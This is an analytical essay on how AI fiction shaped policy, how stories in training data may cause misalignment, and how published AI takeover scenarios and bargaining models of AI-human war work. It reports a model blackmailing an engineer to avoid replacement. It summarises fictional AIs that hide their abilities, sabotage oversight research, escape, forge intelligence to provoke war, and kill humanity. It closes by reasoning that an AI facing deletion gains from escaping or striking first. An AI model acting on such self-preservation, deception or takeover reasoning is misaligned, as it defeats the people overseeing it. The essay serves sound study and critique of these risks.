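*Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, recounts Ronald Reagan's response to the film *WarGames*. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later, at a meeting with advisers and members of Congress about nuclear missiles, he retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September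 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

The film and the directive are both documented, but the link between them rests largely on Kaplan's reconstruction, which is believable because Reagan's question started an official review. Specialists had already been warning since the 1960s that outsiders could break into networked computers, and Reagan happened to hear their warning through the film. The screenwriters had asked one of those specialists, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, whether their plot was plausible.

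He also acted on only part of the plot. NSDD-145 deals with eavesdropping and break-ins, like the teenager's. It doesn't address the film's other danger, a computer that can launch missiles without a crew.

The evidence from Congress is more direct. A 1984 House committee report on the first federal computer-crime law cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. Lawmakers disliked the idea of a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, so in 1987 they gave much of that job to the National Bureau of Standards.

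The evidence about Joe Biden is much weaker. In 2023 he watched *Dead Reckoning*, the first of the Mission: Impossible films about the Entity, also at Camp David. On 30 October that year he signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

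Biden was already concerned. He had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened, and Reed said that fake images and cloned voices had also made an impression on him. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception, which sounds like the Entity, but AI safety researchers had been describing such models for years, so the drafters could have got the idea without the film. Reed's remark is a first-hand account, but it doesn't show that the film changed anything in the order. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

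Warnings from scientists and executives have influenced policy more visibly than films have. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers, cites a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023 by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised that year. The centre also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms from AI, which the governor vetoed.

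Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about Washington. They list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has publicly called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Many critics accept that talk of AI doom gets attention, but object that it distracts from other problems. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics in Bareis and colleagues' review add that the money and regulators' time spent on uncontrollable AI could go towards problems such as monopoly power and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

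In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) writes that the technology industry, politicians and the press have become transfixed by the question of whether rogue AI will end humanity, and that few people ask whether the Department of Defense will. A military analyst's AI-generated report had led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. Biddle thinks this incident could have led to a nuclear war, but that the supposed routes from a language model to human extinction remain vague.

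Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument, which predicts that people who have just read about an AI apocalypse will care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first study, the existential headlines instead made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the argument predicts, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third study, the largest with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Its participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

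This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both, but it doesn't address Biddle's complaint, which is about newspapers, politicians and companies. Front pages have limited space, and a few headlines in a survey can't show what editors would otherwise have printed. Testing that complaint would require comparing press coverage, legislative hearings or research funding over time.

Biddle's example also falls between the researchers' categories. A war caused by AI error could happen with today's systems, like the present harms in the experiments, but it could kill as many people as the disasters in the existential headlines. Governments have continued to discuss this risk. In the same month as his article, the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, and human control of military AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in November. Fear of rogue AI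 may have drawn attention to military errors rather than away from them, though the timing alone can't show that.

### Stories about hostile AI in training data

Fiction might also influence AI systems themselves. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, which includes film plots, reviews and many essays about AI takeovers. If a user tells the model it is an AI, it may predict that an AI in this situation would turn on its operators, and behave accordingly. The AI researcher Alex Turner has called this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

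In tests in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Leistner's (2026) headline was blunter: *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

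The technical post behind the news is more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They also blame its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the blackmail test, the model had to read emails and act without a person guiding it, and they think it fell back on what it had absorbed from the internet. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character Anthropic trained it to play.

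Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The result shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, because the researchers didn't remove the hostile stories and retrain the model. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, although those conversations weren't stories about AI.

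Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained four small language models from scratch, varying the text about AI in each one's training data, and gave them 4,174 questions that each offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals in it. They drew some questions from articles and others from textbooks on AI safety. They wrote extra training documents only about the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether any effect extended to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

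| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI clearly helped, but the filter removed about 9% of the main training documents, including general writing about AI as well as stories about HAL 9000 and other evil machines. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from losing the stories. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs also mixed fiction with imitation research papers and news articles, and they did only modest harm, which didn't spread to the textbook questions.

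Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible explanation is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. But when the researchers added such documents only late in the original training, some of the harm persisted after the further training. The benefit of documents about well-behaved AIs also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

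These models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The researchers didn't have the resources to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than carrying out a deception over days or weeks, so the experiment measured which answers the models tended to choose, not whether they could carry out such a deception.

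For a developer worried about the influence of *The Terminator*, adding good examples of AI behavior to the training data looks more promising than deleting bad ones. Tice and colleagues suspect this is because the documents they added often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has had few examples of that choice to learn from.

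## Which route do researchers' own takeover scenarios and threat models take?

Several researchers have described, step by step, how a misaligned AI could take control from humans, mostly for readers who found the idea hard to picture. The AI gets governments to fight each other in only one of the five scenarios below, and that war stays conventional. All five begin with an AI that hides what it is doing.

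### Secrecy first, then a strike

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set the basic outline for the later scenarios. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises his four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself. In the second, the AI does most of the improving. In the third, "covert preparation", it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the last, "overt implementation", it acts openly, perhaps by killing humans at the outset so that nobody can interfere.

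Bostrom imagines that a superintelligent AI, which could have almost any goal, might invent a weapon that copies itself, spread it around the world unnoticed and set it off everywhere at once. He also mentions that an AI could hijack political processes or hack into existing weapons, which is the closest he comes to the Skynet picture, but he thinks these methods might be needlessly slow. His AI wouldn't need to make humans fight each other because it would expect to win before they could fight back.

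This relies on the AI being extraordinarily capable. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and counts an ability as one only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In a review quoted by the reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like that of an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

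In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He describes a future like the Terminator films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". His argument rests mostly on the number of AIs that could run at once. He assumes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

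Humans could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs need a place where nobody can do that, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent property for them, through lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. They might also fake the records at an AI company, so that its servers appeared to be doing the company's work. From the headquarters they would build or take over weapons until they could beat everyone else. Until then they would mostly avoid small, doomed attacks, as he says a population does on the eve of a revolution. Even if humans discovered the headquarters, they might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

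The arithmetic shows that there could be enough AIs to matter, but not that they would all be on the same side. Karnofsky asks readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that work together against humanity, and he leaves the reason for other essays. He answers the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check by saying that this won't help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with us. That is true, but a sceptic would dispute that they would have more in common with each other.

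### A war to use up the missiles

The one scenario with an induced war is Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025). Clymer is a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*. He calls the story his worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction.

Its AI, U3, belongs to a company called OpenEye. Training erodes U3's original, kindly character and leaves it with aims that the story never fully describes. It plants malicious software throughout OpenEye's data centres and sabotages the company's research on lie detectors for AI. It also lets Israeli intelligence steal a copy of it, and is soon running in Chinese and Russian data centres too. Through front companies, it hires laboratory workers who think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease but are actually making a biological weapon.

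U3 expects this weapon to destroy modern society but worries that surviving armed forces, such as the crews of nuclear submarines, might bomb the factories it needs for rebuilding. So it decides to "let great nations shoot holes in themselves first".

U3 starts by messaging an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound, who believes that a senior official wants a memo about an invasion of Taiwan in three months. The assistant has Chinese staff write the memo, and a CIA informant collects it. After several weeks of similar hints, the CIA is confident that an invasion is coming. Meanwhile, U3 leads Beijing to believe that the United States will attack China's AI supply chains. When American forces prepare for the invasion, their preparations look to Beijing like proof that the United States is about to attack.

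Then an officer on an American ship near Taiwan gets a call. The caller sounds like a senior commander, gives valid authentication codes, and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The strike surprises the president, but he doesn't want to tell voters it was a mistake, and he believes war is coming anyway. Congress authorises force, and within two weeks both sides have fired most of their long-range conventional missiles.

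U3 hopes the fighting will become a nuclear war, but it doesn't, because officials are suspicious about how it began. U3 releases its biological weapon, and the United States and China make peace to deal with the pandemic. U3 then offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. When Russia accepts, the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. Humans order those strikes, knowing roughly what they are fighting, so a rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons would not have prevented them.

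The forged intelligence is the most convincing part of the plan because each lie produces real events that support the other lie. The phone call is harder to believe, because an order to bomb the Chinese mainland would surprise everybody who heard it, and somebody would probably try to confirm it through another channel. The plan also requires a president who would rather fight China than admit an error. Clymer says his guesses are "probably wildly off", and his dates are inconsistent, since the war starts in July 2026 and the pandemic is supposed to start two weeks later but is dated June.

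By the following January only 3% of humanity is alive, and U3 still depends on human recruits to work in its factories. A reader of the story commented that so few people couldn't keep the necessary industry going. Clymer gives U3 hidden bases stocked with machinery and several years to recover, but the objection applies to any AI that attacks before it is self-sufficient, meaning able to keep its power supply, chip production and repairs going without human workers.

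### An arms race that never becomes a war

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely discussed of these scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States keeps racing against China and humans lose control.

In that ending, a company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it has no concern for human preferences. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

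Agent-5 takes over by making itself useful to senior officials, who come to rely on its advice, and by trading favours among them. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans might still be able to shut it down, so it keeps working through existing institutions. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't give it the ability to talk anyone into anything, partly because readers would doubt it. They think the scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

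Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons and the ability to launch a nuclear first strike. China's AI, which is also misaligned, makes the same argument in Beijing. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries build special zones full of AI-run factories. By the end of 2028, the factories are producing a million robots a month.

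Agent-5 uses the fear of war to get the military to hand over what it wants, much as Skynet uses the computer virus in *Terminator 3*. An actual war would have put the new factories at risk. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a joint successor, supposedly loyal to both nations, will replace them. The successor is really a compromise between the AIs, which didn't want to fight each other. In mid-2030 humans get in the way of its expansion, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

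In this story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control, about two and a half years before the attack that kills them. In the meantime, diseases are cured, politics becomes friendlier, and the people who predicted disaster are treated as a joke.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the killing is far from certain to succeed. He points out that the scenario gives humanity powers far beyond today's, and asks what would happen if both sides had them. People with such technology should be able to detect diseases and clean the air much better than we can. This objection works well against a sudden attack by one AI among many, but less well against this one, because by 2030 almost everything people use depends on the attacker's factories and advice. Buterin's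 defences would need to exist before then and be controlled by people who didn't depend on that AI.

### A pandemic and an AI that still needs people

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, makes the broadest claim of these works. According to a LessWrong *Book Review*, the claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, everyone dies. The reviewer would add "probably". The book's scenario takes up only the middle third and, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, is presented as just one example.

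In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which can think across 200,000 chips as a single mind. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes several of the steps Sable takes to hide its abilities. Galvanic gives Sable a set of math problems, and it solves a few but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because the proof would attract attention. When Galvanic makes a smaller version of the model to sell, copies of Sable break into the company's computers and replace the smaller model with the version Sable wants.

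Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone could predict what such an AI would want. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. In one of their book's scenarios, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting turns out to prefer artificial partners and kills the humans.

Sable builds a specialised biomedical model and causes a pandemic that comes in waves. Sable doesn't kill everyone at once because it still needs people to run power stations and factories. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to replace lost workers, which gives Sable more computers and robots. Once it can manage without people, it uses up the planet for its own purposes and they die. There is no war between states because Sable gains more from governments struggling to cope than from governments at war.

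### How often the AI chooses war

| Scenario | Does the AI get states to fight? | Does anyone use nuclear weapons? | How do humans lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | No | A surprise attack with new weapons |
| Cold Takes | No | No | AIs outnumber them and have a base that is safe from shutdown |
| Clymer | Yes, with conventional weapons | Yes, against Russia after it surrenders to the AI | A biological attack, then a long fight with the survivors |
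| *AI 2027*, race ending | No, but AIs drive an arms race | No | Officials come to depend on the AI, which later kills nearly everyone |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No | A pandemic, then robots replace the survivors |

Every row includes a direct attack, though never with stolen nuclear missiles. Before attacking, the AI either builds up its own forces or weakens everyone else's. In all five, the AI first deceives the people who run it, because they are best placed to switch it off.

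The table's five entries are not independent evidence against nuclear war. Karnofsky begins with Bostrom's account, Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's earlier work, and Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story. All five entries were also written to explain how humans could lose everything. Somebody explaining how an AI could cause the worst war in history would have written a different story. A nuclear war probably wouldn't make humans lose everything by itself, and RAND researchers who studied the question in 2025 thought it would be very hard to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons.

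The scenarios differ on whether such a war would help the AI. U3 wants one because it has its own hidden bases and expects armies to attack them. Agent-5 has got the armies to adopt its weapons, so it has little to gain from destroying those armies. Time pressure explains much of the difference. U3 can't wait for governments to hand over power because rival AIs are catching up, while Agent-5's only serious rival is willing to make a deal.

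### What a written scenario can establish

A scenario can refute the claim that a takeover is impossible because an AI has no body or because we could unplug it, since one coherent way around the obstacle is enough. Writing down the steps also shows what the AI would need, and therefore what people could guard. Karnofsky's AIs need servers that nobody can shut down, and Clymer's needs laboratories, willing staff and a way into military communications.

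We can't learn from Clymer's scenario how likely its events are, any more than we could from a film, and its detail tends to mislead people about this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. Their estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to imagine. The detail in Clymer's war has the same effect on a reader, but adding steps to a plan makes it less likely to succeed. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works about 11% of the time.

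A capable planner, however, could switch to another plan when a step failed, as U3 does when its war stays conventional. Takeover by some route is therefore more likely than takeover by any particular route, but no scenario can show how much more likely. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, argues in his review that sceptics who multiply uncertain steps together still struggle to get the chance of disaster within a decade below 5–10%. He puts the overall risk at under 25% and guesses that Yudkowsky's institute would say 95–99%. These figures are judgements, and scenarios can't show which is closer to the truth.

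Stories in which the AI hides its intentions have another weakness as evidence, which is that they fit a world where nothing has gone wrong yet. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book that contains the Sable story, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The complaint in that title is fair about the final stage, but earlier stages should leave some evidence, since a less capable AI would presumably scheme clumsily before a more capable one schemed well. Agent-4, for example, gets caught, though its makers keep using it.

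Scenarios also reflect the state of the AI industry when they were written. *AI 2027* puts one company, OpenBrain, far ahead of its American competitors. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. With more rivals, there are more AIs that might expose each other, but also more that might conclude they have to act early, as U3 did.

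### What governments and companies prepare for

Official threat models divide risks mainly by whether a person or the AI is responsible, so a war that an AI manipulates humans into starting doesn't fit neatly under any heading.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has separate sections on manipulation and loss of control, though a scenario in which an AI forged intelligence reports to start a war would involve both. The report puts manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, because it mainly covers people using AI to influence others. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities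 but not enough to cause loss of control, and that experts disagree widely on how likely that is.

Google DeepMind makes a similar division between people misusing a model and a model acting on its own. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out the abilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm, which would surely include war. The framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control on their own. For these, the test is whether a model can reason well enough about its situation to get around basic monitoring.

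OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the list of dangerous abilities that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks. The first version, in December 2023, had tracked four, including persuasion. At the most serious level of persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI kept the other three, which were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

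To stay on the list, a risk had to meet several tests, such as being measurable and capable of causing severe harm that is either sudden or irreversible. Those tests are reasonable for AI-written propaganda, whose effects usually build up slowly enough for someone to respond, but they suit a forged warning in a nuclear crisis much less well. Still, the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped would have done little to protect against such a warning, because it measured how persuasive a model was to ordinary people. Clymer's naval officer checks a code and finds it correct, so he doesn't need to be persuaded of anything unusual. The cyberattack category, which OpenAI kept, is more relevant to his case.

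Three months later, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI put manipulation back on the list for its signatories, which include OpenAI and Google. They must assess four risks in their most powerful models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code's description of manipulation includes deceiving large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which would include a president or a general. However, each company largely chooses its own tests.

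## When would an AI have reason to fight humans openly?

In the takeover scenarios, the AI usually hides its intentions until it expects to win. The AI would lose much more in an open war, in which both sides know they are fighting. Political scientists have long asked why states fight such wars, since war destroys things both sides want. If the two sides could foresee the outcome, they could agree to it beforehand and avoid the damage.

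*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models war as a failure of bargaining. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to AIs and humans. Goldstein concludes that they would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength and distrust each other's promises, the two problems that most often stop enemies from striking a deal.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

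Suppose an AI and humanity both want a pot of resources, such as computers, electricity and land. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War causes losses of cA to the AI and cH to humans, measured as shares of the pot. On average, the AI gets p − cA from fighting and humans get 1 − p − cH. The AI therefore prefers any peaceful settlement that gives it more than p − cA, and humans prefer any that gives it less than p + cH. The settlements between those two figures, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range.

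If the pot is worth 100, the AI's chance of winning (p) is 0.4 and war costs each side 10, the AI expects 40 − 10 = 30 from a war and humans expect 60 − 10 = 50. The AI gains from any deal that gives it more than 30, and humans gain from any deal that gives it less than 50. If they settle on 40, each side gets 10 more than it would expect from fighting. The range of such deals, from 30 to 50, is as wide as the two costs combined, so as long as war costs something, some deal is better for both sides, even if neither likes the other or cares whether the other survives.

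Goldstein replaces the two separate costs with a single fraction of the pot that the war destroys. If a war destroyed a fifth of the pot, the range in this example would be 32 to 52, but the argument would be the same.

The model assumes that each side values a part of the pot and doesn't like to gamble with its survival. Some AIs might not fit these assumptions. If an AI cared only about making sure nobody could ever switch it off, 40% of the world's computers might be worth nothing to it, and it would prefer a 40% chance of total control. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and can think of only one possible example, Hitler. The rarity of such leaders isn't very reassuring about AIs, because AIs get their goals from training.

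The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize however they like. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add payments or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to a deal is a lack of trust, because the two sides could draw lots if each believed that the loser would accept the result.

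### How the bargain fails

Now suppose the AI believes it would win 70% of the time, while humans still put its chances at 40%. The AI expects 60 from a war and won't accept less, but humans will offer at most 50. At least one side is wrong about the odds, and they may not find out which until they fight.

The AI and humans could try to share information about their strength before fighting, but each has a reason to mislead the other, because seeming stronger would get it a better deal. Revealing the truth can also weaken a side. An AI that planned to win by using hidden flaws in military software couldn't prove its strength by pointing them out, because humans would fix them. Fearon makes the same point about states with secret war plans.

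Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning a war between humans and AIs would be unusually hard to estimate. Nobody has fought one before, much of it might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons wouldn't hurt a machine. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and developers can't read an AI's plans from the numbers inside it. But he recognises that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He suggests they would disagree because AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and because many people will go on thinking of AI as a tool that can't fight back.

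The point about human overconfidence is more convincing, because it requires only one side to be mistaken. If humans think the AI has no chance of winning, they will offer it at most 10, the amount they would lose by fighting. An AI that correctly puts its chances at 40% will want at least 30. Its refusal to back down may not change their minds. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win.

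A bargain can also fail when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the AI would have a 40% chance of winning today, but everyone expects its chance to rise to 80% by the time they divide the pot. By then the AI would expect 70 from fighting, so humans can expect to keep at most 30 if they wait, compared with 50 if they fight now. The AI could promise to take only 40 later, and both sides would gain if it kept its word. But once it was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could enforce it.

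The AI hasn't done anything hostile in this example and may not intend to. Fearon stresses that the side in decline attacks because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. A power shift therefore gives humans a reason to strike first, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that understood this would have a reason to strike before humans did, or to hide its strength until it was too late for them to strike.

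Goldstein expects AI to gain power because models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and because AIs increasingly help to build better AIs. He considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous changes, since two sides can adjust a bargain to keep up with gradual ones. As evidence of such jumps, he cites a 2022 study in which language models abruptly became able to do certain tasks as they grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo countered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit for nearly correct answers. Even so, an AI whose abilities grew smoothly could gain power suddenly, for example if an army connected it to weapons.

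Some bargains would shift power. If the AI agreed to let humans keep a working off switch, the humans could later use it to take back everything else they had promised. If they agreed to remove the switch, the AI could demand more. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded tiny islands near Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the result was a costly war that both countries had wanted to avoid. An off switch is even harder to bargain over than territory because it can't be divided.

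Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would go once it started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that enemies limit their wars by respecting what he called "focal points", lines that both sides can recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein thinks many of these would be missing in a war with AIs. An AI may have no homeland, and no civilians whom humans could spare in return for the safety of their own. Its data centres may be inside human cities. Each side might then see no reason to hold back, and expect that the other will not hold back either.

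This is the weakest of his three arguments. If two sides both preferred a limited war and coordination were the only obstacle, they could talk to each other, so Fearon finds it far-fetched that a pair of states would fail to agree. AIs can already talk to people fluently. An AI would also have plenty of physical assets to lose, including data centres, power lines and chip factories, and humans could offer to spare those if the AI spared their cities.

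In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke makes the broader objection that the conditions in Fearon's model are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute became a war and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The same objection applies to Goldstein's paper, which gives good reasons to think that AIs and humans would find it harder to make peace than two states with a similar quarrel, but no way to calculate how likely a war is.

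### Goldstein's remedies

To prevent misjudgements, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work inside, war games that include AIs, and AIs that analyse evidence much as people do. To prevent power shifts, he would limit how fast AI improves and stop AIs from improving other AIs. To help keep a war limited, he would make the two sides more alike, which could mean separating civilian AIs from military ones, giving AIs bodies, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica. He also adapts a 1955 suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for attacks. A modern list might pair each human city with a cluster of AI computers.

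Better tests and slower growth would be useful even if war is unlikely. But a limit on growth would have to hold for every company and country, and each would be tempted to break it. An AI state could make war more likely. If it had its own power stations and chip factories, the AIs would be much closer to self-sufficiency, so they would have a better chance of winning a war and would lose less by fighting one.

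The remedies can also work against each other. Goldstein wants AIs to reason like humans so that the two sides will agree about the odds. He also wants a wide variety of AI designs so that AIs will find it hard to unite against us. But AIs designed to reason like humans would also reason like each other, which could make it easier for them to unite.

He hopes political rights would also help, because democracies almost never fight each other. He would either give AIs citizenship in existing democracies or help them set up a democratic state of their own. But his evidence comes only from human democracies, which have much else in common, such as trade and alliances, and none of which has had an electorate that could copy itself overnight.

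*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that AIs bargaining with each other could be better than people at making promises that others can trust. If two rival AIs could rely on each other's promises but not on ours, they would find it easier to make peace with each other than with us, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

### Too weak to fight, or too strong to need to

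Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems pose little threat and much stronger ones could defeat humans so easily that a theory of war would not be useful. The table applies the same model to three AIs of different strength, with a pot of 100 and a war that costs humans 10.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | What the AI expects from war | AI shares that both sides prefer to war |
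|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | −5 | 0 to 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 30 | 30 to 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 98 to 100 |

The weakest AI would be better off getting nothing than fighting a war. It might offer to work in exchange for some of what it wants, since humans would lose little by agreeing. It might instead wait if it expected to become stronger.

But waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to be around later, and AI companies routinely retire old systems. An AI that expects its makers to delete it gains nothing from peace and would be no worse off if defeated, so even a 5% chance of winning is better than none. It would be more likely to try to escape than to declare war, but under the model it has no reason to stay passive. It might accept deletion if it expected its replacement to have the same goals.

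At the other extreme, a deal is still possible in the model with an AI that is almost certain to win, but it would leave humans with at most 2. The AI would have little reason to negotiate for so small a gain. It could probably gain more by attacking without warning, before humans could damage it.

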